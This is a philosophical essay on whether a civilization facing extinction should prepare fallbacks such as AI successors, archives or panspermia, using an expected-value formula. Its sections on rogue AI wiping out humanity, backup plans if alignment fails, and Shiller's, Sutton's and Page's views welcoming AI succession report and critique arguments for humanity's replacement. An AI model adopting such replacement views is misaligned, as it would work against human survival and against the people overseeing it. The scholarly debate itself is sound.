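# Whether a civilization at risk of extinction should pursue other ways to carry value forward

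## Human extinction, moral value and the idea of a fallback

A fallback channel is a way for moral value to continue or arise after humanity is gone or has lost control of its future. Writers on human extinction have suggested creating artificial minds to take our place, leaving archives for whatever intelligent species comes next, and sending living organisms to other planets. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, for example, want humanity to prepare artificial successors in case it dies out. The same effort could go into preventing extinction, so the question is whether a civilization that doubts its survival has good reason to put any effort into a fallback.

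Doubt about humanity's survival is fairly common among people who have studied it. *The Future of Humanity*, a 2009 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, collects some earlier estimates. The philosopher John Leslie had put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 percent. The astronomer Martin Rees had given our present civilization no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom had written that it would be misguided to assign less than 25 percent to an existential disaster in this century. He also noted that such estimates are probably biased, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

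These figures are more than twenty years old, and they are judgements rather than measurements. They also estimate different things. Leslie asked whether humanity would survive. Rees asked whether our present civilization would, and it could collapse and still leave people alive. Bostrom asked whether there would be an existential disaster, which he defined in a way that allows our species to disappear without one occurring.

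### Extinction without an existential catastrophe

"Existential risk" commonly means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Bostrom, without mentioning humans, defines an existential disaster as an event that would cause "the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Uploading is the conversion of a human mind into software. Bostrom suggests that prosthetic chips could gradually replace parts of the brain or, more likely in his view, that a powerful computer could emulate someone's neurons from a detailed three-dimensional map. If everyone chose uploading over a few centuries and nobody had biological children any more, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but Earth-originating intelligent life would survive. If the uploads lived well, it is hard to see what potential anyone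 would have lost. The same could largely hold for artificial minds with no human original, the "mind children" (Hans Moravec's phrase) that Bostrom thinks might dominate humanity's more distant future.

An existential catastrophe can also happen without human extinction. Bostrom considers a singleton, a world order with only one independent agent at the top. In the past, when one country stopped developing, others carried on and eventually conquered it or forced it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitor, and new surveillance technology might make it immune to revolt. If such a regime permanently froze the world in a miserable state, that would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of humans lived on.

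A machine that kills everyone and then spreads through the galaxy is an awkward case for Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The machine comes from Earth and is intelligent, so if we count it as life, the first half of the definition doesn't apply. Whether the case qualifies then depends on the word "potential", and the definition alone doesn't specify potential for what. Bostrom recognizes the problem. He imagines a sphere of technology expanding from Earth at a significant fraction of the speed of light, and remarks that the lives and experiences "(if any)" inside it would depend on how the process began. A sphere full of good lives might look the same from outside as one with no experiences in it.

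The definition has a second gap, and some fallback channels depend on it: it sets no limit on how long an interruption in intelligent life may last. If humans died out and the descendants of raccoons built cities fifty million years later, those descendants would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so it is unclear whether human extinction would have been an existential disaster or only the start of a long interruption. The definition also excludes alien civilizations, however valuable, because they originate elsewhere. Anyone who cares about value wherever it occurs will find that restriction arbitrary.

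Some philosophers use "human" to cover any descendants with moral status comparable to ours, biological or not. On that usage, a machine civilization that descended from us and had such status would be humanity, and our replacement by it wouldn't count as human extinction. This broad definition settles a question that ought to be argued. Using "human" to mean only members of *Homo sapiens* keeps the disagreement visible.

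The process of dying out is different from the state of extinction that follows. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, many would die in pain and terror, and no archive or successor would make their deaths any better for them. A fallback can at most leave something of value in the time afterwards.

### Whose interests count, and who takes over

To judge a future without humans, one has to know whether it contains any moral patients, which are beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. Unlike a thermostat, a dog is a moral patient, so kicking one wrongs the dog and not just its owner. Philosophers disagree about whether software could ever be a moral patient, and the requirement they usually propose is consciousness. A machine civilization with no moral patients could be highly active and still have no value, at least on views where value requires someone for whom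 things go well or badly.

Value is impersonal if it does not depend on which individual or species realizes it. If contentment has impersonal value, an equally contented hour is worth the same in a human, an octopus or a machine. Human partiality is the view that we may or should give special weight to the survival of our own species. For example, someone with this view might rescue humanity ahead of an equally happy alien civilization simply because humanity is ours.

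A person can hold both impersonal and partial views. A mother can agree that a stranger's child matters as much as hers and still save her own child from drowning first. But the balance between the two views largely determines how much a fallback could be worth. On a purely impersonal view, a good enough successor could make up for nearly all of the future value lost through human extinction. On an extreme partial view, where only human lives count, a non-human successor would make up for none of it. Most people are presumably somewhere in between, and few have had reason to work out where.

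A successor is a being or civilization that takes humanity's place in shaping the future. The city-building raccoons and a society of uploads would both be successors. The term is neutral, since a successor might be kinder or crueller than we are, or might have no inner life at all.

An unaligned AI does not try to do what its human developers or users want. This definition follows from one that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, where an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An aligned AI can still make mistakes, just as a human assistant who tries his best but books the wrong train is still aligned with his employer. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano described a stereotypical unaligned AI as one that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish.

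An unaligned AI would not necessarily produce a worthless future, though the paperclip example makes it easy to assume so. Alignment concerns whose wishes a system tries to serve, which is a separate question from whether the resulting world contains anything good. An AI could faithfully serve a tyrant, and one that ignored our wishes could still build a society well worth having. Christiano therefore uses a separate term, "good successor", for an AI we could be content to hand the future to even though it was not built to do what we want.

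### Replacement, fallback, acceleration

People often conflate three claims when they argue about successors. Let H be the value of a future that humans continue to shape, S the value of a future that successors shape, and N the value of a future with neither.

- Replacement: successors would be better than humans, so S > H. If this is right, there is a reason to hand over even when humanity is in no danger.
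- Fallback: successors are second-best if humans fail, so H > S > N. The reason to prepare them exists only because humans might not make it.
- Acceleration: we should therefore develop the means faster.

The replacement view ranks a future with successors above a human future, and the fallback view ranks it below, so the two views cannot both be true of the same successors. Both rank a future with successors above one with neither humans nor successors, which is probably why people confuse them. Proof that machine lives could be rich and worthwhile would support this shared ranking, but it would not show that a future with successors is better than a human one. That requires a comparison with what humans would have done with the same future.

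A 2026 newsletter essay from the research group Forethought comes close to the replacement claim. It makes a case for handing off to AIs that pursue the good. To the worry that the result would be alien to human values, it replies in part that the default future is likely to be highly suboptimal anyway, so a handoff only has to be better than that, and that human values will shift dramatically over long stretches of time whatever we do. The essay also suggests a deal in which present values govern the region of space around us while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. This is a mild form of replacement, because it compares the handoff with the future humans will probably make rather than the best they could make, and because nobody has to die out under the deal. Unlike a fallback, it would give us reason to hand over most of the universe even if human survival were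 certain.

No ranking of H, S and N is enough to justify acceleration. Someone who believes in replacement might well want to go slowly, since a botched successor could be worth no more than N and there may be no second attempt. Someone who supports a successor only as a fallback has to consider how hurrying affects the chance of human survival. Suppose a successor future would be worth half as much as a human one, and an empty future nothing. Then a crash programme that lowers the chance of human survival by one percentage point has to raise the chance of a successor future by two points to make up for the loss. It might, but advocates of acceleration would have to show this separately, because the case for having a fallback doesn't.

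Christiano's position illustrates how the fallback claim can be held on its own. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he discusses what humanity might leave behind for an intelligent species that evolves long after we are gone. He would like to tell them to worry about killing everyone, advise them on institutions that make this less likely, and warn them about AI alignment before they have thought of it themselves. He also says there that he spends most of his time on technical AI safety, because he thinks AI systems that push the long-term future in a direction we don't like are one of the main ways we could ruin it.

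A man who works mainly on protecting H and gives some thought to S can consistently say that he does not expect the later species to do better than we would, and that nobody should build anything dangerous sooner for that species' sake. Leaving a message in the ground is no reason to develop a technology sooner. If anything, the plan favors caution, since in Wiblin and Harris's summary the message omits engineering hints that would speed up the development of dangerous weapons.

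In *Estate Planning for Humanity*, the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins draws a comparison with writing a will, which fits this attitude well. People who write a will don't usually think their heirs deserve the house more than they do, and they aren't in a hurry to move out.

### The channels

The main proposals differ in what humans would have to make, who is supposed to receive it, and above all how long the wait would be. Directed panspermia, in the last row, is the deliberate sending of living organisms to other planets.

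| Channel | What is sent | Who or what receives it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial minds | Working minds (AI systems or uploads), possibly with self-replicating space probes | Nobody: the minds are themselves the successors | No wait, if they can keep themselves running when humanity ends; spreading between stars comes later |
| Messages and archives | Text, data and perhaps DNA, stored to outlast us; or a signal that other stars could detect | A later intelligent species on Earth, or an alien civilization | Perhaps 50 to 100 million years for a species on Earth; unknown for aliens |
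| Life sent to other planets (directed panspermia) | Microbes or other hardy organisms | At first nobody: a planet where they might survive and evolve | Years within the solar system; tens of thousands of years to another star at the speed of the Voyager probes; then possibly billions of years of evolution |

The times in the lower two rows are very uncertain. The 50 million years come from Hawkins, who asks his readers to imagine a new species becoming intelligent after that long. The 100 million come from *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity’s data on the Moon*, which proposes lunar capsules of data and DNA. The only example to reason from is Earth, where a species able to send and receive signals from space has appeared once, very recently, after billions of years of life. Hawkins sees no reason why this couldn't have happened a hundred million years ago among the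 dinosaurs. The figure of "billions of years" for organisms on another planet assumes that evolution there would take about as long as it did here.

Even the shorter wait is a problem for anyone who wants to leave a message. Hawkins expects almost every document, film and recording to be gone within a million years or so, and the next readers to arrive after about 50 million. He therefore wants a more permanent archive in satellites orbiting the Sun, since a single event might destroy part of the Earth. The Moon paper proposes burying its main message near one of the lunar poles. The DNA is also meant to help the next civilization reconstruct humanity. If that worked, the channel would bring back human beings, so even someone strongly partial to humans could want it.

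Which channel would work also depends on the cause of extinction. In *Sending a message to the future*, Christiano (2018) roughly calculated that a programme costing about $10 million could reduce the badness of extinction events by about one part in 300, but he limited this to extinctions not caused by AI. This limit makes sense because an asteroid or an engineered pandemic might spare enough animals for intelligence to evolve again, whereas an AI that had wiped out humanity could prevent another intelligent species from evolving, or still control the planet when one did. Artificial minds have a different weakness. Until they can supply their own electricity, spare parts and factories, a war that destroyed human industry would stop them too.

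## How low odds of survival become a reason to invest in a fallback

Someone who thinks humanity has only an even chance of surviving might conclude that we should start preparing successors. She might equally conclude that we should try harder to survive. To get from low odds to a fallback, she has to accept something like this argument:

1. There is a large chance that humanity will be lost.
2. Whatever comes afterwards could have some moral value, though less than a good human future.
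3. We can do something now to raise that value.
4. The same effort would achieve less if we spent it on prevention.
5. We should spend effort where it adds the most expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together.
6. Therefore, we should spend some effort on a fallback.

Even a firm opponent of replacing humanity can accept a fallback if the odds of survival are low enough. The online essay *Why I am not a successionist* rejects choosing to let superior AIs take our place. Its author prefers her own kind as she prefers her family, and she wouldn't have her relatives killed to make room for smarter and kinder people. But she agrees that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would make sense to try to build a worthy AI successor. She thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low, so for her the case is hypothetical.

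### The formula

Near-inevitable extinction is a much gloomier assumption than even odds, and a little algebra shows how much the difference matters. Let p be the chance that humanity is lost. Let f be the average value of what follows if it is, on a scale where a good human future is worth 1 and an empty one 0. Then:

Expected value = (1 − p) + p·f

If there is a 40 percent chance that a successor worth 0.5 would follow humanity's loss, and otherwise nothing of value would, then f is 0.2. This value may be above zero even if we do nothing, because other intelligent life could arise.

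Cutting p by a small amount δ moves that much probability from a future worth f to one worth 1, so it gains δ(1 − f). Raising f by φ only pays off if humanity is lost, so it gains p·φ. The fallback is therefore the better use of the same effort when

φ/δ > (1 − f)/p

The right-hand side is the number of points by which a project has to raise f for every point the same money would have cut from the risk.

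| Value of what would follow anyway (f) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

If nothing of value would follow us, a fallback project has to do ten times as much as prevention to be equally worthwhile when the risk of extinction is 10 percent. At 90 percent risk, it still has to do slightly more than prevention.

The threshold also falls as f rises, because a better fallback makes prevention less valuable. Cutting the risk by ten percentage points gains 0.1 if nothing would follow us, but only 0.05 if f is 0.5. Similarly, a fallback is less valuable when humanity is safer, so the two are partial substitutes.

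If f were 1, prevention would gain nothing, and if f were above 1, as on the replacement view, prevention would do harm. That sounds monstrous, partly because the formula leaves out the suffering and the lives cut short in the catastrophe itself. If these count as a loss of c, prevention gains δ(1 − f + c), which is positive even when f is 1.

These thresholds apply to the next bit of effort, and the first money spent on a neglected project often does the most. By Christiano's rough estimate of the benefit of a $10 million message, spending the same money on prevention would do more good if it cut the risk of extinctions not caused by AI by more than one part in 300, or about 0.03 percentage points if that risk is 10 percent. So a civilization could spend nearly everything on prevention and still find one cheap fallback worth having.

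### Why the odds are bad

The gain from prevention, δ(1 − f), doesn't depend on p, so a percentage point of prevention is worth just as much when survival is unlikely, even though a fallback is worth more. Low odds may, however, change how many percentage points a given effort adds.

The formula can also be written as 1 − p(1 − f), so halving the risk is worth exactly as much as halving the fallback's shortfall from a good human future. If p = 0.9 and f = 0, the expected value is 0.1, and either cutting p to 0.45 or raising f to 0.5 brings it to 0.55. If a given prevention budget always removes a tenth of the existing risk, it removes one percentage point from a 10 percent risk and nine from a 90 percent risk. The fallback is then the better investment if φ is more than a tenth of (1 − f). That condition doesn't depend on p, so if prevention works this way, worse odds are no reason to favor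 a fallback more.

When there are several independent threats, reducing one of them helps less the larger the others are. Suppose one threat has a 50 percent chance of ending humanity and another has an 80 percent chance. Our chance of surviving both is 10 percent. A project that cuts the smaller threat to 40 percent raises that chance by only two points, to 12 percent, but would have raised it by ten points if the larger threat didn't exist. If extinction is certain whatever we do, δ is zero and any fallback that works at all is the better investment.

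A pessimist who argues for a fallback has to explain why the odds of survival are low. If people have neglected a danger they could fix, she should probably fix it instead. The argument for a fallback is much better if there are many dangers and nobody knows how to stop most of them.

### Robots that learn to be us

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) start from a situation in which human survival is hopeless. They hold that because humans are sentient, conscious and rational, we collectively have absolute intrinsic value, which means we are valuable in ourselves and not just as a means to something else. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that life on Earth matters on a cosmic scale if nothing beyond Earth has intrinsic value. They conclude that if extinction would destroy this value, we should try to rescue at least part of it.

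The argument concerns slow threats, such as irreversible climate change or repeated epidemics of incurable viruses. A nuclear war would leave no time to build successors, so the only ones would be those people had prepared in advance, and there would inevitably be few of them.

Lavazza and Vilaça take their model for the successors from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a seriously ill girl wants a robot to study her daughter and take her place if she dies. They imagine humanoid robots doing this for many people. A robot would learn a person's posture, voice, knowledge, affections and tastes. It would receive memories as stories, images, sounds and smells rather than by reading the brain directly. Other robots would start from average human psychology, with selected traits added, instead of copying a particular person.

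Lavazza and Vilaça expect that these robots would probably not be conscious as we are, and accept that they would preserve only part of the value of a human world. But the robots might also restart life from chemicals or speed up the evolution of beings like us. Suppose they are worth nothing in themselves but have a 10 percent chance of producing a conscious civilization worth 0.8. Building them then raises f by 0.08, which adds 0.04 to expected value if the chance of extinction is 50 percent. If f was zero beforehand, reducing the chance of extinction by four percentage points would add the same amount.

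The case for the robots is strongest when nothing can save humanity, but a collapsing society would struggle to build a new population of machines. Most of the work would have to happen earlier, while prevention could still help. A civilization that could build self-maintaining robots for a ruined Earth could probably also use them to run sealed shelters for some surviving humans. Lavazza and Vilaça consider whether a superintelligent AI might rescue us instead, and reply that its remedies might come too late for the climate and that it might not find a cure for every virus. This is fair, but a shelter could protect people without repairing the climate.

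### Choosing what to pass on

Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that anyone could build billions of such robots, so someone would have to choose whom to copy. They ask whether to copy only the young, whether to exclude criminals, and whether to favor artists or old people for their experience. Copying moral heroes might not be enough, because a society sometimes benefits from toughness as well as kindness.

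Lavazza and Vilaça propose that a machine-learning algorithm, a program that learns patterns from data, select the basic traits of all the robots and the individuals to replicate. The best experts would train it, with the world community as a kind of supervisor. Lavazza and Vilaça presume that the shared traits would include rationality and an aversion to harming others. They think the question is almost impossible to settle by majority vote, although people could vote to rely on the algorithm. They also want its reasoning to be open to inspection, its data to be fair, and its performance to remain reliable on new cases.

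To learn which traits make a robot society flourish, the algorithm would need examples of robot societies that flourished and others that failed, and there are none. Its trainers could use human history instead, but they would have to decide which human societies count as successes. People disagree about that, which is why Lavazza and Vilaça wanted an algorithm.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) accept part of this criticism. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, they reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon that machine learning can't guarantee successors much better than us, since it would rely on human concepts. They add that nobody could predict how the robots would behave once they began to interact in a changed environment. Both points make φ in the formula uncertain. φ could even be negative if a bad choice of traits produced successors that shut out something better, and no humans would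 be left to correct the mistake.

### Prevention first

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, raises the concern that Lavazza and Vilaça accept the prospect of extinction too quickly, and that the resources successors would require might do more good in preventing it, including through work on AI safety. In terms of the formula, this means that φ/δ is below the threshold. That may well be right, but Erler doesn't estimate either quantity, and the objection doesn't show that the formula is wrong.

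A rule that we should focus only on prevention would contradict the formula, because no value of φ could then justify a fallback. Erler mentions such a focus but doesn't insist on it, and adds that one could reasonably call it irresponsible to ignore what happens if prevention fails.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that avoiding extinction and developing successors are compatible. They want to use AI for both, with the successors as an insurance policy. They defend this fallback without claiming that successors should replace us. They don't see our imperfection as a reason to speed up our extinction, and they don't find it ethically attractive to create posthumans if this puts human life at risk.

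But compatible projects can still compete for money and researchers. The reply works best for research that both cuts the risk and improves the fallback, since nobody has to choose between the two. Work on making AI trustworthy may be an example. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that an AI built to save us would need to be as trustworthy as one built to succeed us. It is less clear how copying people's voices and tastes into robots would help anyone survive a virus.

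The comparison with insurance does suggest a reason for a fallback that the formula misses. People buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout, because losing a house would be so much worse than paying the premium. The formula, however, counts a rise in value from 0 to 0.1 the same as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Someone who especially dreads a universe with nothing of value in it could give the first small amount extra weight, which would favor a cheap and modest fallback over an ambitious one. People might also try less hard to prevent extinction once they had a fallback, in which case f and p would rise together.

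### Charismatic threats

People can also invest too much in a fallback. Lavazza and Vilaça, in their reply to Erler, take up Nicholas Agar's description of AI as a "charismatic extinction threat". Agar and Vilaça develop the idea in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025). The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for a quality that makes people treat someone as if he had superhuman powers. Agar and Vilaça extend the word to dangers, and their main example is Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

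Agar and Vilaça combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's view that we have a "finite pool of worry". If we use too much of it on an AI like Skynet, too little is left for climate change, which people in rich countries tend to experience as bad weather and bumpy flights. Agar and Vilaça distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons. A paper showing that a relative of the fungus in *The Last of Us* had infected mice would be a good reason to worry more about fungi, but the television series isn't. They compare someone who worries too much about AI to a tourist who pays for mercenaries to rescue him from terrorists in a place with no history of terrorism.

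This point concerns p, especially how we divide it among the possible causes of extinction, but it doesn't establish what p should be. Agar and Vilaça acknowledge that they haven't analyzed how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and they grant that ChatGPT was real evidence for worrying a bit more. A film can also lead us to underestimate a danger by making it easy to laugh off.

If they are right, though, the case for the robots may become stronger. Robots could be useful on an Earth that has become too hot for humans, whereas a hostile AI might never let them run. If we should worry less about AI and more about the climate, the robots therefore have more chances to be useful. But a scenario's charisma can inflate hopes as well as fears, as Lavazza and Vilaça warn in their reply to Erler. Android heirs are a more exciting prospect than a stockpile of face masks, so a planner should distrust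 her estimate of φ for the same reason she distrusts her estimate of p.

### If AI is the cause

Erler's objection about a rogue AI does require changing the formula. Such an AI could plausibly interfere with any plan to create successors, since it might want the same computing resources. The formula doesn't account for this because its single p and single f average over all the ways humanity could be lost. Suppose p is 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from AI and 0.2 from everything else. If the robots would work only in the other cases, their gain is 0.2·φ instead of 0.5·φ, and with f at zero the threshold rises from 2 to 5.

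Lavazza and Vilaça anticipated this objection and suggested that a network of successors might be able to thwart the rogue AI if enough of them were ready in time. Erler answers that a network powerful enough to protect the successors should also be able to prevent human extinction from the same cause, so the AI safety problem would already be solved. This seems mostly right, though hiding a few machines from a hostile AI might be easier than defending eight billion people from it.

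Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI could itself be a "super-successor". Humans would have created and educated it, so it would incorporate much of what we have been and done. Erler finds this unlikely in the scenarios that people usually fear. In these, a powerful and typically unconscious system pursues a goal we gave it in a way we didn't foresee, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. Its designers would have built it as a tool, so we have little reason to expect it to have the qualities we want in a successor.

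This disagreement is about f. In their reply to Glannon, Lavazza and Vilaça cite a 2024 test by Mei and colleagues as some evidence that AI resembles humans. In games and questionnaires that measured traits such as trust, fairness and cooperation, ChatGPT-4 behaved much like randomly sampled people. But a system that had just killed everyone would have shown that it was quite unlike most people, so we can infer little from the test about what it would do next.

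Developers could try to influence what a rogue AI would be like instead of hoping that it turns out well. Forethought's *Project Ideas* describes backup plans in case alignment proves very difficult and people fail to coordinate on not building powerful misaligned AI. Some misaligned systems would still be preferable to others. *Strategic Moderation Goals a Plan B to AI alignment*, an online post, proposes giving the AI a simple goal of minimizing something that humans don't care about. Its author thinks this could be much easier than aligning the AI with human values, which are far more complex. If so, φ/δ would be high. But the author acknowledges that if we can't control an AI's goals at all, a simple goal may be as hard to instill as a complicated one.

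Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* makes a similar point about evidence. If alignment has failed, we were probably wrong about something important in how AI models acquire their values, so we should have less confidence that we could steer the rest of those values. An AI might still learn the values that are easy to check during training while failing to learn others, so the backup plan isn't hopeless. But φ has to be estimated for the worlds where alignment has failed, which are also where our methods are most likely to fail. Suppose a project would raise f by 0.2 if we understood training well, but would do nothing in the three out of four failures where we didn't. Then φ is only 0.05. At even odds of alignment failing, and with f at zero, prevention would match the project by cutting the risk by just 2.5 percentage points, instead of the 10 needed if the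 project worked in every failure.

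## Whether a future without humans could be good

A fallback can be worth much only if some future without humans would be good. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent, and the best possible successors would be worth 0.01 on a scale where a good human future is worth 1. Then even a perfect fallback adds only 0.005 to expected value, the same as cutting the chance of extinction by half a percentage point.

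How high f could be depends on why humanity's survival matters. Billions of people will die even if humanity lasts, many of them horribly and too young. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. Moral views differ on whether those others have to be human.

### Welfare in any being

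On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare altogether, whoever enjoys it, so f could reach 1 or go higher. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), doesn't commit himself to the total view, but he thinks it morally irrelevant whether our descendants are made of silicon. He argues roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness.
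2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and the decay of old age.
3. If we can make later generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if different people will exist as a result.
4. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures with much better lives.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort.
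6. Therefore, once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the resources.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be the good and decent thing to do, but doesn't say we would have a duty to do it.

Shiller mostly defends the third step. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own economic gain. But a different energy policy would also change which people meet and when they conceive children, so the victims of the bad climate would never have existed under a better policy. If their lives are worth living, the harmful policy hasn't made them worse off. It must be wrong because it leads to less well-being overall. He argues that if we have to avoid choosing a lower level of well-being,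 we should expect to have a similar reason to choose a higher one. He adds that most policies do the future both harm and good, and if only the harm counted, we might have to reject nearly all of them.

He also replies to several objections. If struggle and failure make life richer, he says, we could give artificial creatures the ideal amount of both, including gambling problems or bad luck in love. Medicine might be able to perfect humans instead, but our bodies would still need a lot of food and space. And if the world would be poorer without any humans, we could keep a few in small communities.

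The last reply exposes a weakness in Shiller's argument, which compares artificial lives with human lives even though a future that humans shape could contain both. If humans kept our solar system and artificial minds took the rest of the galaxy, humans would use one star out of more than 100 billion, so the resources saved by our extinction would hardly matter. They would matter much more on a single crowded planet, and Shiller is mostly thinking of Earth.

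So Shiller's case for replacement is incomplete. A fallback requires only that artificial lives can be worth living, and nobody has to choose extinction. But the successors Shiller describes are made by designers who can choose every trait and have time to get it right. A civilization about to be lost may have neither that control nor that time, so we can learn from his argument how high f could be, but very little about its likely value.

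On the total view, f also depends heavily on how many successors there are. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) cites two estimates of how many people could live in the future. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next 10 million years. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. If a good human future would contain the larger number, successors who never leave Earth have an f of about 5 × 10^−44, however happy they are. For someone who accepts these figures, a fallback is worthwhile only if it has some chance of producing a civilization that spreads through space.

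### People who welcome succession

Shiller would let everyone live out their lives. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems through reward), has gone further. He imagined AIs taking over and killing us all, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. He said that we succeeded our own predecessors, and that it would be arrogant to think our form should last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

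Sutton's remark at most supports the claim that f is not far below 1. He doesn't say there that successors would be better than us, or that we should prepare them in case we fail. The appeal to our predecessors is also weak. One form of life has often followed another, but some of those changes may have been for the worse. We are glad humans came along because we value the lives humans lead, and nobody knows yet whether the AIs that killed us would lead lives of any kind.

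Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly came closer to the replacement claim. According to a *New York Times* account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, he told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". But winning a competition for resources only shows that the winner is the best at competing. Rats, for example, have wiped out birds on many islands, and few people think this improved the islands.

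The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella also argues for replacement, but only by what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we should gladly let it determine the future instead of us. Someone who accepts this demanding condition has good reason to oppose any successor that doesn't meet it, including one that wins the sort of competition Page described.

### Loyalty to our species

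The philosopher Bernard Williams defended special concern for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) explains and defends Williams's argument. Williams denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. Humans simply matter more to us, and he didn't think we should be ashamed of that.

Critics such as Peter Singer object that belonging to a species is no better a reason for special treatment than belonging to a race. They want to base moral status on properties such as sentience or rationality. Williams asked why those properties should count. If they count because we care about them, then being human should count too, since we also care about that. If they count because the universe is better for containing them, the critics are relying on the cosmic point of view themselves.

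He then imagined aliens who are wiser and kinder than us, and who conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. He suspected that people who reject the human prejudice would have to collaborate with the aliens. Those who resisted could appeal to loyalty to their species, much as a people may resist being absorbed by a more powerful culture.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that species boundaries are arbitrary. If we discovered that half the people around us were based on silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't much mind. Grau answers that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbors would clearly fit it. This is a good answer, but it makes loyalty to humans less exclusive than it first seemed. If silicon neighbors can be human in this sense, uploads might be too, and perhaps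 even robots who had grown up among us.

Another objection, from the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, is that people who value humans for their complex culture aren't merely favoring their own kind, because they also think more highly of an animal with culture than of one without. By the same reasoning, they should see some value in a successor with a culture of its own.

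Williams's view ranks a fallback below human survival but doesn't rule it out. The resisters have to choose between humans and aliens, whereas a fallback matters only once humans have already lost. Williams also thought we have reason to extend our sympathies to other animals, and his argument allows us to extend them to whoever comes after us. How much lower f should be is a separate question, and Grau, who argues that being human can count morally, deliberately leaves open how much it counts.

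### A chain of generations

Samuel Scheffler's reason for caring about humanity's survival has more to do with our own lives. Danaher describes Scheffler's two main thought experiments in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. In one, you will live to a normal age, but you know that 30 days after your death an asteroid or something similar will destroy all human life. In the other, everyone has become infertile, so the people now alive are the last. You don't die early in either case, but Scheffler thinks that knowing humanity will end would still devastate us, because so much of what we do depends on there being people after us. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer might well wonder why she should continue.

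In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that, in one specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than humanity's survival. The prospect of humanity's imminent disappearance would do more to undermine our ability to lead lives we value than the prospect of our own deaths would.

Danaher argues that artificial offspring could continue the chain of generations. He thinks the infertility case shows that we don't need a genetic connection to future generations, because even people who had never planned to have children would despair. He cares instead that our successors share our broad values and projects, such as science and art. He thinks robots might even be better heirs than human children because they would be less fragile, though he accepts that we could have both.

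The infertility case doesn't quite show this. It suggests that we care about strangers' children as well as our own, but those strangers are all human. To find out whether robots would console us, we would have to add them to the story and see if the despair went away. For some people it might. But the cancer scientist's cure would be of little use to artificial offspring, since Danaher wants them to be well protected from diseases like ours.

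So a fallback is compatible with Scheffler's reasoning, as long as the successors are enough like us to care about what we leave unfinished. Artificial minds that carried on our universities and orchestras would be much better heirs than microbes on another planet. A species that found our archive after 50 million years would fall somewhere in between.

If Danaher is right, a credible fallback would also have a benefit that f omits. It would make life more meaningful for people alive now, even if humanity survived and nobody ever needed the successors.

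### Humanity as something to preserve

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity lasts. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to want to sustain it.

People often feel this way about an ancient forest. If it were cut down and a larger, healthier one were planted elsewhere, they would still think something irreplaceable was gone. Similarly, a successor civilization could be full of happy lives without making up for the loss of humanity. But someone who mourns the old forest can still value the new one. Final value therefore gives us a reason to put prevention first, and it keeps f below 1 unless the successors' own value outweighs the loss.

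It also gives us a reason to prefer fallbacks that preserve something human. Which ones do so depends on what it means for humanity to survive. According to the paper *‘Humanity’*, Frick raises that question without giving a positive answer. If survival requires members of *Homo sapiens*, then only something like the lunar DNA archive would help. If it requires the continuation of human culture, artificial minds that kept our languages and institutions going might count as partial survival.

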